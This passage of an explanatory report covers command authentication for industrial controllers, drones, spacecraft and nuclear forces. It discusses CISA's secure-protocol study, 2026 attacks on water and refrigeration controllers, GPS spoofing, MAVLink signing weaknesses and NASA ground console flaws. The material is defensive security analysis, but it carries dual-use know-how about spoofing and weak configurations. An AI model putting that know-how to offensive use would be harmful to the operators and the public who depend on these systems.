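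A limit on how many devices one command can reach would have helped with KA-SAT. Viasat first noticed the attack at 3:02 a.m. UTC, and modems were still dropping off the network two hours later. If the network had passed on potentially disabling commands to at most 500 modems an hour, the intruders could have disabled about 1,000 in those two hours, instead of at least 27,000. But they controlled part of the management system, so they might have raised the limit unless separate equipment enforced it. The same limit would also slow down urgent security updates, and updating 30,000 modems would take 60 hours.

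### Switching by hand

Staff can still operate equipment on site when every remote command is suspect. ICS-CERT advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Companies first need to disconnect such a system, as the Ukrainian companies did in 2015 when they cut infected computers off from the grid.

At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruders remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have tried to stop the turbine again. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, which made the investigation harder. The plant had good reason to put heating first in midwinter, but a company that keeps copies of its logs elsewhere can reset its controllers without losing that evidence.

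How long manual recovery takes depends mainly on how many places people have to visit. If Kyivoblenergo had ten crews in 2015, each would have had to reach three substations in three hours, which is feasible within one region. Enercon's turbines stood at more than 1,200 wind farms, and its technicians needed weeks to restore the connections. Manual operation also requires switches that work without the network and people who know how to use them, so a utility that removes either to save money will take longer to restore power after an attack.

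## Why industrial equipment still accepts unauthenticated commands

Industroyer and FrostyGoop could operate equipment in Ukraine because the controllers had no way to check who was sending commands. Secure versions of industrial protocols solve this problem, and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes CISA as saying they have been available "for over two decades". To find out why so few companies use them, CISA interviewed owners and operators of industrial equipment and published the results on 10 February 2026 as *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*.

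### What owners told CISA

The title alludes to a 1999 experiment by Whitten and Tygar, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, in which most volunteers failed to sign and encrypt an email correctly in 90 minutes. CISA likewise looked at what makes the technology difficult to use. It studied what motivates owners to secure their communications and what stops them, according to *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) by WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for US water utilities. The interviewees worked in water and wastewater, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture.

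According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, equipment owners wanted authentication, particularly message signing, because it prevents spoofing and unauthorised commands. But upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus a licence fee. Owners also have to train staff and manage keys. Many found the costs of dividing up and monitoring their networks more predictable and easier to justify.

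The blog post *securing operations vs operators*, from the security software vendor BlackBerry, says that nearly every operator interviewed mentioned difficulty managing certificates. Most needed an outside firm to set up and maintain the certificate system. Responsibility was also often unclear, because operators look after the field devices while a separate security team looks after the certificates.

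Many operators resisted secure communication partly because they wrongly assumed it meant encrypting everything, which would prevent their monitoring tools from reading the traffic and make faults harder to find. But signing alone leaves messages readable. CISA recommends signing OT traffic broadly and encrypting only sensitive items such as passwords and key exchanges. It advises owners to start with remote access and firmware uploads.

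Operators also feared delays. According to Help Net Security, IEC 61850, a standard for substation communication, sets a limit of 3 milliseconds for certain messages that protect equipment, such as an order to open a breaker during a short circuit. Sending an authentication tag takes almost no time on a modern substation network, but an old controller may take too long to compute one, especially a digital signature, which requires much more computation than a MAC.

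Interviews can show what owners fear, but not how often secure protocols cause outages. Some of the technical limits are real, though. Richard Groome of the security firm e2e-assure argues in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that many sites cannot safely add cryptography to existing equipment and must rely on monitoring and other layers of protection until they buy new devices.

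### What a secured protocol adds

DNP3 is a protocol that electricity and water companies use to communicate with remote equipment. In its original form, a controller that receives a correctly formatted order to open valve V-12 to 20% simply opens the valve. DNP3 Secure Authentication, as the 2012 standard describes it, adds a challenge:

1. The control room sends the order in the usual format.
2. The controller recognises an order that could move equipment. It holds the order back and replies with a random number and a sequence number.
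3. The control room computes a MAC over this challenge and the order, using a temporary key that both sides hold, and sends it back.
4. The controller computes the MAC itself. If the two match, it opens the valve. If they differ, or no answer arrives in time, it refuses.

The random number prevents replay. The MAC ties the answer to this particular order, which a patrol's paper challenge cards could not do. The controller does not need to challenge harmless requests, such as one for the current water level.

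Both sides also store a long-term key. They use it only to exchange new temporary keys, typically every few minutes, so an attacker who works out a temporary key cannot use it for long. The company still has to manage a long-term key for every controller.

The challenge delays each order. If a message takes half a second to cross a radio link, a challenged order takes effect after a second and a half instead of half a second. The standard therefore has a faster mode, in which the control room sends the MAC with the order, so the order takes effect after half a second. The control room computes this MAC using a rising sequence number and data from an earlier challenge.

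Modbus Security sends ordinary Modbus commands through a connection protected by TLS, the protocol that secures websites. The control room and the controller authenticate each other by presenting certificates and proving that they hold the matching private keys. The sender's certificate can also state a role, such as "operator" or "maintenance engineer", which the controller uses to decide what the sender may do. The drawback is that somebody must renew the certificate on every device.

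### Replacing a controller or adding a gateway

A company can buy new controllers that support a secured protocol, or it can keep the old ones and put a gateway in front of them. Suppose it has 300 controllers at 25 sites and new ones cost $3,000 each. Replacing them would cost $900,000 before labour. Installing one gateway at each site and another at the control room, at $4,000 per gateway, would cost $104,000.

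The control-room gateway adds a tag to each command. The site gateway checks the tag, removes it and passes the original command to the controller. This protects the radio link or telephone line between the two buildings, where an outsider could most easily interfere. Commands are still unprotected between the operator's workstation and the control-room gateway, and between the site gateway and the controller.

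An intruder at the workstation can therefore still get a valid tag for a false command. At the controller end, a contractor's infected laptop can command every controller on the site without passing through a gateway. At the smaller Polish heat plant, where intruders spent a week inside the network, a single gateway at the entrance would not have protected the controllers from one another. Putting a gateway in the same cabinet as each dangerous machine would leave only a short cable exposed, but buying hundreds of them would use up most of the savings.

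CISA and its partners suggested in their 2025 buyer's guide that, as old devices fail, companies gradually replace them with secure ones that have a gateway built in. Each new device uses the secured protocol wherever it can and translates for the older devices around it. If controllers last 20 years, a company with 300 of them would replace about 15 a year, so after five years three quarters would still be old. WaterISAC expects the industry to be dealing with insecure protocols for decades.

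In the meantime, the new devices have to accept some unauthenticated traffic, so an attacker might pose as an old device that cannot use the secured protocol. The company can limit the danger by keeping a list of the devices that still need the old protocol and removing each one from the list when it is replaced.

The new equipment must also be able to change its cryptography. A controller that a company buys now may still be in use when quantum computers can break today's digital signatures. If its signature method is fixed in hardware, the company will have to replace the controller again.

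### An expired certificate at a pumping station

Operators told CISA that an expired certificate might cause a controller to discard a critical safety message. This is a serious objection, because missed renewals are likely. A company with 300 certificates that each last two years will have three lapses every two years if its staff miss one renewal in a hundred.

Suppose a pump fills a town's water tank, and the pump controller's certificate expires at midnight on a Saturday. At 2 a.m. the tank is low, with 600 cubic metres left, and the town is using 100 cubic metres an hour. An operator in the control room orders the pump to start.

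If the system fails closed, the control-room software rejects the controller's certificate and ends the connection, so the order never reaches the pump. The operator has six hours to get someone to the site, which should be enough unless the screen shows only "connection lost" and the technician spends the night looking for a radio fault.

If the system fails open, the control room and the controller go back to the old protocol. The pump starts, but the controller now accepts orders from anyone who can reach it.

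If the system fails loudly, as the 2025 guide recommends, the control room accepts an expired certificate but raises an alarm, and both sides keep checking keys and messages.

| Rule after the certificate expires | Operator orders the pump to start | Outsider without a key sends a false order | Thief with the controller's key poses as the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | Order does not get through | Controller refuses it | Control room refuses the connection |
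| Fail-open | Pump starts | Controller obeys it | Control room believes the thief, who does not even need the key |
| Fail loudly | Pump starts and an alarm sounds | Controller refuses it | Control room believes the thief, but an alarm sounds |

As the last column shows, an expiry date limits how long a stolen key remains useful. A company that never enforces expiry dates loses this protection. It can still withdraw a certificate if it knows the key was stolen, but this works only if its equipment checks for withdrawn certificates. Some operators in the 2026 study considered ignoring expiry dates until they trusted the system.

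A grace period would be a reasonable compromise. For 30 days after the certificate expires, the system could still accept orders to start and stop the pump but refuse changes to the controller's program, which can wait until someone renews the certificate. The alarms should start well before the expiry date, since it is known in advance.

Buyers need to ask what a manufacturer means by failing loudly. CISA's guide suggests signing without encryption, and also an interim "opportunistic TLS mode" in which an expired certificate "will generate logs but not prevent communication". In ordinary use, opportunistic TLS often means falling back to an unprotected connection when the secure one fails, which would make the controller fail-open. Logging the problem also isn't enough if nobody reads the log, so the operator needs to see the warning on the screen.

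### Attacks on water controllers in 2026

The recent attacks on American water companies required much less skill than breaking a secured protocol. The attackers looked for programmable logic controllers (the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves) that anyone could reach from the internet.

CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began a campaign of this kind in November 2023. The group compromised at least 75 devices, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and six other agencies. At the time, it was best known for replacing the display on operators' screens with an ideological message.

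The attacks that the agencies have tracked since at least March 2026 went further. The intruders rented servers and used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to badly configured controllers. They copied the controllers' programs, then changed or deleted parts of them. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The changes also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without warning.

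The FBI and its partners attribute these attacks to an Iranian-affiliated group and describe CyberAv3ngers' earlier work as similar. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, attributes a campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom to CyberAv3ngers itself. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the group spent 18 months building up its rented servers and needed no custom malware. Its traffic could therefore look like an engineer's normal work.

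In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 American water and wastewater systems. Over 30 were in Minnesota (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that the attackers changed passwords and network addresses. Some utilities had to operate their equipment by hand or tell residents to boil their water. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) describes suspected links to Iran, but CISA had not attributed the attacks when it published the count in late August.

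According to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026), many of the controllers were connected directly to mobile-network modems. Utilities use these modems to reach remote pumps without sending a technician. The FBI and its partners recommend a gateway that requires a password and a one-time code. Such a gateway can preserve remote access even if the controller itself supports neither.

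They also recommend a much simpler protection, a physical switch on some controllers that prevents anyone from changing the program remotely while it is in the "run" position. Staff need to check the program before turning the switch to "run", because it would also lock in a malicious program. After that, an engineer must visit the site for every update.

Other attackers are using AI to gain access to controllers. In August 2026, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from five US agencies, warned of AI-generated scripts that imitated legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers with default or minimal authentication settings. The agencies named no culprit and thought the attackers were mainly exploring and testing. They said AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed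 to write such tools. A protocol's obscurity therefore protects equipment less than it used to.

These cases partly support owners who chose to divide up their networks rather than buy secured protocols. Taking a controller off the public internet would have stopped most outsiders at much lower cost. But it does not stop an intruder who is already inside the network, as in the Polish heat plant, so a company that has done this still has a reason to authenticate commands to its most dangerous equipment.

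### Overheated freezers

In October 2026, attackers took control of cooling units in up to 700 French supermarkets and raised temperatures as high as 50°C, according to *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026). The spoiled food cost millions of euros. Supermarket chains in at least seven other European countries then reported attacks on dozens of stores. *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers also targeted refrigerators in European blood banks.

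On 5 November, five US agencies warned of such attacks. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) reports that the agencies named neither the attackers nor the manufacturers. They listed three methods of attack: bypassing authentication, injecting code and exploiting weak settings. A secured protocol might not help against the first two, because a flaw in the controller's software can let an attacker bypass a check even when it is switched on.

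The agencies also told owners to review the range of temperatures their controllers accept. A food freezer never needs a target temperature of 50°C, so its controller could refuse that setting from anyone, including the store manager. Freezers also have heaters to melt ice, and the attackers could force them to defrost continuously, so the controller would also need a maximum defrosting time that nobody could change over the network.

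## Command links to drones and spacecraft

A technician can drive to a pumping station that has stopped responding to commands, but cannot reach a drone over hostile territory or a satellite in orbit. Operators command drones and satellites by radio, and most drones also need satellite signals to determine their position. An attacker who interferes with either signal can bring a drone down in the wrong place. In the best-known case, the two sides still disagree about whether anyone attacked the drone.

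### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 Iran obtained an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone operated by the CIA. According to AIN (2011), Iran said on 4 December that it had shot the drone down, and an Iranian news agency credited the military's electronic warfare unit with helping. Iranian television showed the aircraft four days later.

ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, said the drone held by Iran might be one that was flying over western Afghanistan the week before when its operators lost control of it. ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) reports that a Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, said there was no indication of hostile activity.

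An anonymous Iranian engineer then gave a much more detailed version in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. By his account, they never had to break into the remote-control link. He said the landing damaged the drone's underside because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres.

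A senior American official called this claim "ludicrous", according to Fox News. The specialists interviewed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* also doubted it, because Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft, jam its encrypted GPS signal and replace that signal with one the drone would accept. Most thought a fault and a rough landing more likely. Iran replied that a crash would have done more damage, but when Iran displayed the drone, banners hid the landing gear.

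A fault is the more likely explanation, partly because the Iranian account changed from shooting the drone down to guiding it to a landing. But the United States did not explain how the drone could have come down by accident and remained nearly intact.

### The White Sands experiment

The loss of the RQ-170 led Todd Humphreys' group at the University of Texas at Austin to study drones, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012). In June 2012 the group tested GPS spoofing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and Humphreys described the result to the U.S. House of Representatives the next month.

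The target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone of a type that police used. Its operator ordered it to hover 50 feet above the desert. From a hilltop half a mile away, the group sent false GPS signals indicating that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it towards the ground to compensate. A safety pilot took over at about 10 feet.

The drone's GPS receiver had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the others. The check did not catch the false signals because they were all consistent with one another.

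The White Sands experiment used civilian GPS signals, which had no authentication. The RQ-170 probably received the encrypted military signals, which is why Humphreys found the Iranian claim hard to believe. The experiment's result would apply to the RQ-170 only if that drone had fallen back on the civilian signal, and nobody has publicly shown that it did. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) later set out the theory behind such captures.

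A drone can check for false GPS signals by comparing its GPS position with data from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. Humphreys estimated that a spoofer might add a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared to a small drone's apparent movement without this check detecting it. For a larger aircraft with better sensors, the limit might be 0.1. A steady false acceleration *a* causes a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds, so after one minute the small drone could be 900 metres from where it seems to be, and the larger aircraft 180 metres. Better sensors slow the deception, which gives the crew or the software more time to notice it.

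Humphreys recommended that civilian drones over 18 pounds carry navigation equipment that resists spoofing, and that the government add an authentication signature to a civilian GPS signal. In July 2025, the European satellite-navigation system Galileo began offering an authentication service that lets a receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo. An attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay.

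The drone industry replied, as quoted by IEEE Spectrum, that some drones had backup navigation and that a controller was always ready to intervene. But a controller can intervene only while the command link works, and according to the Iranian engineer, the attackers started by jamming that link.

At White Sands, the drone followed a genuine order to hover at 50 feet but relied on a false altitude reading. An authentication tag on that order would have been valid, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Protecting the position signal does not stop forged commands, so a drone also needs a separate check on its orders.

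### How MAVLink signs an order

MAVLink is an open protocol through which many drones exchange orders and flight data with their ground stations. Its second version, MAVLink 2, includes an optional check on the sender, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies. The documentation calls the result a signature, but it is a message authentication code (MAC), because the drone and the ground station share one 32-byte secret key. The sender computes it as

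tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key ‖ header ‖ payload ‖ checksum ‖ link number ‖ time stamp)

The payload holds the order, and the header includes the sender's identity and the message type. The link number, time stamp and tag add 13 bytes to each message.

Unlike HMAC, MAVLink's signing formula hashes the key and message only once. But MAVLink sends only 48 of the hash's 256 bits, so an attacker who wanted to lengthen a message without the key would first have to guess the other 208.

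A 48-bit tag has 2^48 possible values, or about 281 trillion. An attacker who tried 1,000 a second against one message would need about 8,900 years to try them all, and on average would find the right one in half that time. During a 30-minute flight, the attacker could make 1.8 million attempts, with about a 1 in 156 million chance that any of them would succeed.

The key can be much easier to guess if the owner makes it from a password, which the specification allows. An attacker who records one signed message can test passwords on a computer without transmitting anything to the drone. Eight random lower-case letters give 209 billion possibilities, and a computer that tests a billion a second could try all of them in three and a half minutes. A randomly generated key avoids this problem.

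### Time stamps and stored keys

To prevent replay, each message carries the time in units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. The drone discards a message stamped earlier than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. Someone who blocks an order could therefore still deliver it up to a minute late, but only if they also block every newer message from that sender on that link until then.

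The drone also has to retain the time while it is switched off. MAVLink recommends saving it at least once a minute. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, saves it when the owner installs the key and when the drone shuts down properly, according to its documentation page *MAVLink Message Signing*. Most owners just pull out the battery, so the saved time usually stays at the day they installed the key. If that was in March and the drone restarts in June, an order recorded in April may look new until a fresh signed message moves the clock forward.

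The owner creates the key on one machine, often the ground station, and copies it to the drone over a secure connection. PX4 accepts a new key only through a USB cable, so nobody can change it by radio. PX4 stores the key on a memory card, where anyone who captures the drone can read it. If a company's whole fleet shares one key, losing one drone exposes all the others, as with the 300 valves. MAVLink permits a different key for each connection, though its standard software libraries support only one per link.

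### Settings that let unsigned orders through

PX4 leaves message signing off by default, so the drone accepts every message. The owner can require signatures on all links or on all except USB, but the drone will still accept every message until the owner also installs a key.

MAVLink lets manufacturers make further exceptions. A drone may accept unsigned messages until the first signed one arrives, or after someone holds down a button while starting it. It may also accept wrongly signed messages, for example so that an owner can find a lost drone whose key has become corrupted. Under the specification, a system that accepts wrongly signed messages should display a conspicuous warning.

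Even at its strictest setting, PX4 accepts unsigned reports on radio quality, nearby aircraft and collision threats, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. These reports are not orders, but a false one could make the drone turn back or land if its owner has set it to avoid other aircraft automatically. Rejecting unsigned reports would avoid this risk but could make the drone ignore a real aircraft.

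Compatibility is another reason to leave message signing disabled. Under MAVLink's rules, software that does not support signing must discard signed messages, so an owner who enables signing may lose contact with an older ground station.

### What a drone does when valid orders stop

A jammer, a hill or a broken antenna can cut the link between a drone and its operator even when commands are signed. The drone then follows a rule that someone chose before take-off.

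| Rule after losing the link | Where it works well | What a jammer can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | The route is clear and the battery is sufficient | The mission ends, and the drone may lead an enemy to its operator |
| Land at once | Open ground below | The drone comes down near the jammer, who may capture it |
| Hover or circle | Short interruptions | The drone stays in one place and uses up its battery |
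| Continue the mission | A planned route that is safe without supervision | The operator cannot change or cancel the mission |

An attacker who can also send a false position may cause a returning drone to fly to the wrong place, as the engineer claimed happened to the RQ-170, or a hovering one to drift or descend.

Owners can combine the rules. An inspection drone that is 6 kilometres from its launch point and flies at 10 metres a second needs 10 minutes to return. If it has 18 minutes of battery left and keeps three in reserve, it can hover for five minutes in case the link recovers, then fly back. If wind makes the return too long, it should land at a site the owner picked in advance. The drone's software should restart the five-minute countdown only when a message with a valid tag arrives. Otherwise an attacker could keep the drone hovering by sending it invalid messages.

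An armed drone needs a stricter rule. Returning with a live weapon may endanger its own side, landing may let the enemy capture the weapon, and continuing may kill someone the operator has just recognised as a civilian.

### Autonomy and recall

A drone that can navigate by camera and recognise its target does not need the command link for the last part of its flight. Jamming therefore has less effect, but the operator cannot call the drone back once the link is lost. If the link fails 5 kilometres from the target and the drone flies at 100 km/h, the operator cannot stop it during the last three minutes.

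On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones launched from lorries to attack bombers at Russian air bases. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. The targets were large parked aircraft at known locations, so being unable to recall the drones mattered less than it would in an attack on a road with civilian traffic.

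One compromise is to let the drone fly on without a link but release its weapon only if it has received a signed approval within, say, the past minute. A jammer could prevent the attack by blocking the approval. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to drop the approval requirement, even though it leaves the final decision to the operator.

### Unprotected links in the war in Ukraine

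Small attack drones in Ukraine often send their pilots unencrypted analogue video. Enemy troops with a suitable receiver can watch it and see where the drone is heading, which warns them but doesn't give them control of the drone. Unencrypted video has been a known weakness since at least 2009, when American forces found that militants in Iraq had used cheap software to download live video from Predator drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

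Ukraine has also sent false satellite-navigation signals to divert Russia's long-range Shahed drones, some of which have strayed into Belarus. Its air force regularly reports drones that disappeared from radar without being shot down. Jamming and mechanical faults can have the same result, so those totals do not measure how many drones followed a false position. Russia has responded with antennas that suppress signals from unwanted directions.

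Takeovers through forged flight commands are harder to confirm. An observer who sees a drone turn around cannot tell whether an enemy has taken control of it, a jammer has triggered its automatic return, or its own pilot has changed course. The drone's log could show which of these happened, but the side that captures the drone seldom publishes the log.

Both armies have controlled some drones without radio, using a thin optical fibre that unrolls in flight. A distant jammer cannot interrupt the signal, and a forger would need access to the cable. But the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break.

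Satellite network operators can add a further control by restricting access. In early 2026, after Russian forces had fitted Starlink internet terminals to attack drones, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, and the network stopped serving unlisted ones in Ukraine. This authorisation by device shuts out terminals that Russia bought elsewhere, but a captured terminal may keep working until its Ukrainian owner reports the loss.

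### Interference with two American satellites

A satellite operator has the same two problems as a drone pilot and is less likely to recover the equipment. In 2011 a commission that advises the US Congress on China reported four incidents involving Landsat 7 and Terra, two American Earth-observation satellites. SpaceRef's *2011 Report to Congress* (2011) reproduces the details.

| Date | Satellite | Minimum duration | Did the intruder complete the steps needed to send commands? |
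|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2007 | Landsat 7 | 12 minutes | Not stated |
| 20 June 2008 | Terra | 2 minutes | Yes, but sent none |
| 23 July 2008 | Landsat 7 | 12 minutes | No |
| 22 October 2008 | Terra | 9 minutes | Yes, but sent none |

The operators discovered the 2007 incident only after the similar one in July 2008. The commission linked the incidents to China because the methods seemed consistent with Chinese military writings, but it had no specific evidence of who was responsible.

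In *Hacked Satellites?*, Grego (2011) disputes that the incidents were attacks at all. NASA confirmed two "suspicious events" on Terra but said nobody had sent the satellite commands, taken data or done damage. Both satellites distributed their pictures freely, so an intruder had little to gain from them. A draft of the commission's report pointed to a commercial ground station in Svalbard, Norway, that used the internet, but the final version left it out. Grego points out that the commission never said whether other satellites using the station had similar trouble. That would have been useful evidence, because a fault or intrusion at a shared station could have affected many customers.

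### Authenticating commands to spacecraft

NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) cites incidents on civilian command links as a reason for its rules. It requires NASA missions to encrypt commands all the way from the operations centre to the spacecraft. If the main link is encrypted, any backup link must at least authenticate commands.

The binding requirement for the main link calls for encryption but does not mention authentication, which NASA only recommends "to the extent possible". This is a weakness because encryption alone may let an attacker alter a command without reading it. Many modern encryption methods include authentication, so a mission can meet both the requirement and the recommendation by using one of them.

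Some missions may use weaker protection. A small, low-priority spacecraft without propulsion may authenticate its commands without encrypting them, presumably because an intruder could not steer it into another satellite. Missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth may relax the controls on the radio link if those controls would seriously hamper the mission and the threat is low. At its farthest, Mars is about 22 light-minutes away, so a mistake with a key could take a long time to diagnose. A random-number challenge would also require a round trip of about 44 minutes, so a counter is more practical.

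NASA also asks missions to protect the details of hardware commands, which the spacecraft's electronics carry out directly, without flight software. Engineers can use these commands to rescue a spacecraft whose computer has stopped working, so any authentication check on them has to work without the computer too.

The shared international method is the Space Data Link Security protocol, which places a security header and trailer around the data. It is set out in *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) by CCSDS, a committee whose members include eleven space agencies, among them those of the United States, Europe, China and Russia. Each mission chooses its protection, but the committee's baseline is authentication for commands and authentication combined with encryption for data coming back. ISO (2016) has adopted the protocol as an international standard.

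A flaw in the software can undo a sound protocol. *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* reports that an AI tool from the start-up AISLE found a flaw in CryptoLib, a program that protects NASA's links to spacecraft, and fixed it within four days. AISLE's researchers said the flaw could have let hackers seize control of countless missions. The company has an interest in making its discovery sound important, but the flaw went unnoticed for three years in security software that anyone can inspect.

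### A ground console without a login

In August 2026 Yuval Elbar, a researcher at the security firm Cycode, disclosed a flaw in AIT-GUI, a browser-based ground console from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that operators use to send commands to spacecraft and instruments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NASA Ground Control Software Flaw Enables Unauthenticated Commands*, the console did not check who was sending a command, so anyone who could reach it over the network could use it.

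If an operator opened a malicious website, the site could bypass the firewall by making the operator's browser send commands to the console from inside the network. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

NASA fixed the flaw in version 2.5.2. Version 2.5.1 had closed a different flaw that let outsiders open a session and send commands without a password, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-60112*. Teams that had installed only that update were still exposed to the first flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-60113* describes a third missing check, in the toolkit's interface to the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft.

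Fadelli (2026), in *NASA Ground-Control Software Flaw Could Allow Unauthorized Spacecraft Commands*, found no public report of an attack or an affected mission. The danger depended on how each team had set up the console. If a later machine added an authentication tag to everything the console sent, the spacecraft would accept a forged command, as the KA-SAT modems did. The Aerospace Corporation warns that an intruder in a ground system may also be able to manipulate the keys and counters.

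Cycode advised teams with exposed consoles to review their command history. The history may show commands that nobody remembers giving, but a console without a login cannot record who gave them.

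## Codes and locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces authenticate orders far more strictly than NASA's console, which would send a command for anyone who could reach it. An American missile crew may act on a launch order only if a code in the order matches one in the crew's own safe. The missile also needs an unlock code, which the crew does not have until the order arrives. The exact procedures are secret, but declassified documents and former officers have made the outline public.

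### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when an authorised leader orders its use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem. A measure that helps meet one requirement often makes the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a thief can also stop a crew whose code arrived garbled. Armed forces treat a weapon that fails to fire as a danger too, because an enemy who expects such failures may hope to strike first and escape retaliation.

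US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, quantifies the "always" half with a reliability figure for its command procedures, according to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). The figure is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit the weapon.

The launch procedure for Minuteman missiles, which stand in underground silos, is a compromise between the two halves. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, explains that five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew casts one vote when both its officers turn their keys, and two votes launch the missiles. Suppose each crew has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, receiving the order and acting on it.

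| Votes needed to launch | Chance that a genuine order succeeds | Officers needed for an unauthorised launch, if they had the unlock code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 2 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 4 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 6 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 8 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 10 |

Requiring a second vote barely reduces reliability and doubles the number of conspirators needed for an unauthorized launch. Requiring votes from all five crews would make a genuine order fail about 40% of the time. The calculation assumes that the crews fail independently, but an attack on the squadron would probably hit several at once. The military therefore also keeps aircraft that can launch the missiles.

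The two-vote rule also makes it hard for officers to block an order. Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch, because the other two crews have enough votes.

### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The order then goes through these steps:

1. The president contacts a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, and chooses a war plan. A military aide who is always nearby carries a summary of the plans in a briefcase known as the "football".
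2. Officers at the centre challenge the president to prove his identity. He replies with a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit".
3. The officers send the crews an emergency action message, a short encrypted order that names the plan and the launch time. It also contains authentication codes and unlock codes.
4. Each crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its code with the one in the message.
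5. If the codes match, the crew unlocks the weapons and launches them at the stated time.

A submarine launch reportedly requires at least four people. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear command at Princeton University. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), he estimates that up to 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order, and that submarines could start firing after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

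The president's exchange with the command centre is a challenge and reply. The crews do not challenge anyone, so their check works even if they can receive messages but not send them.

Submarines have an additional check. According to Blair, they would surface to confirm a launch order that arrived without any earlier increase in alert. Surfacing takes time and gives away the submarine's position, but an unexpected order to start a nuclear war is suspicious enough to justify both.

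### Three codes with different purposes

The code on the president's card, often called "the nuclear codes", proves his identity to the command centre but cannot unlock a weapon.

| Code | Who has it | What it does | What a thief could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification code | The president | Shows the command centre that the caller is the president | Try to impersonate the president to the command centre |
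| Authentication code | Command centres, with a sealed copy in each crew's safe | Shows the crew that the order came from a command centre | Make a false order look genuine, but leave the weapons locked |
| Unlock code | Command centres, until they send it with an order | Lets the crew use the weapon | Unlock a weapon he could already reach, but not convince a crew to fire it |

Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw Reagan's card away with his clothes, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish. In both cases, the main danger was that the president might have been unable to prove his identity in an emergency. To misuse the card, a thief would also have had to reach the command centre and sound like the president, although voice cloning has since made the imitation easier.

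The command centres are a more serious weak point because they hold both of the other codes. Blair notes that when the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the president. An intruder who controlled a command centre's systems might therefore be able to send an order that every crew would accept, much as the intruders in Viasat's management network sent valid commands to its modems.

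One defence against a rogue insider is two-person control, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Each person must be qualified to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule applies to everyone in the chain of command except the president. A Department of Defense directive also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that can reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without permission.

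### Locks inside the weapon

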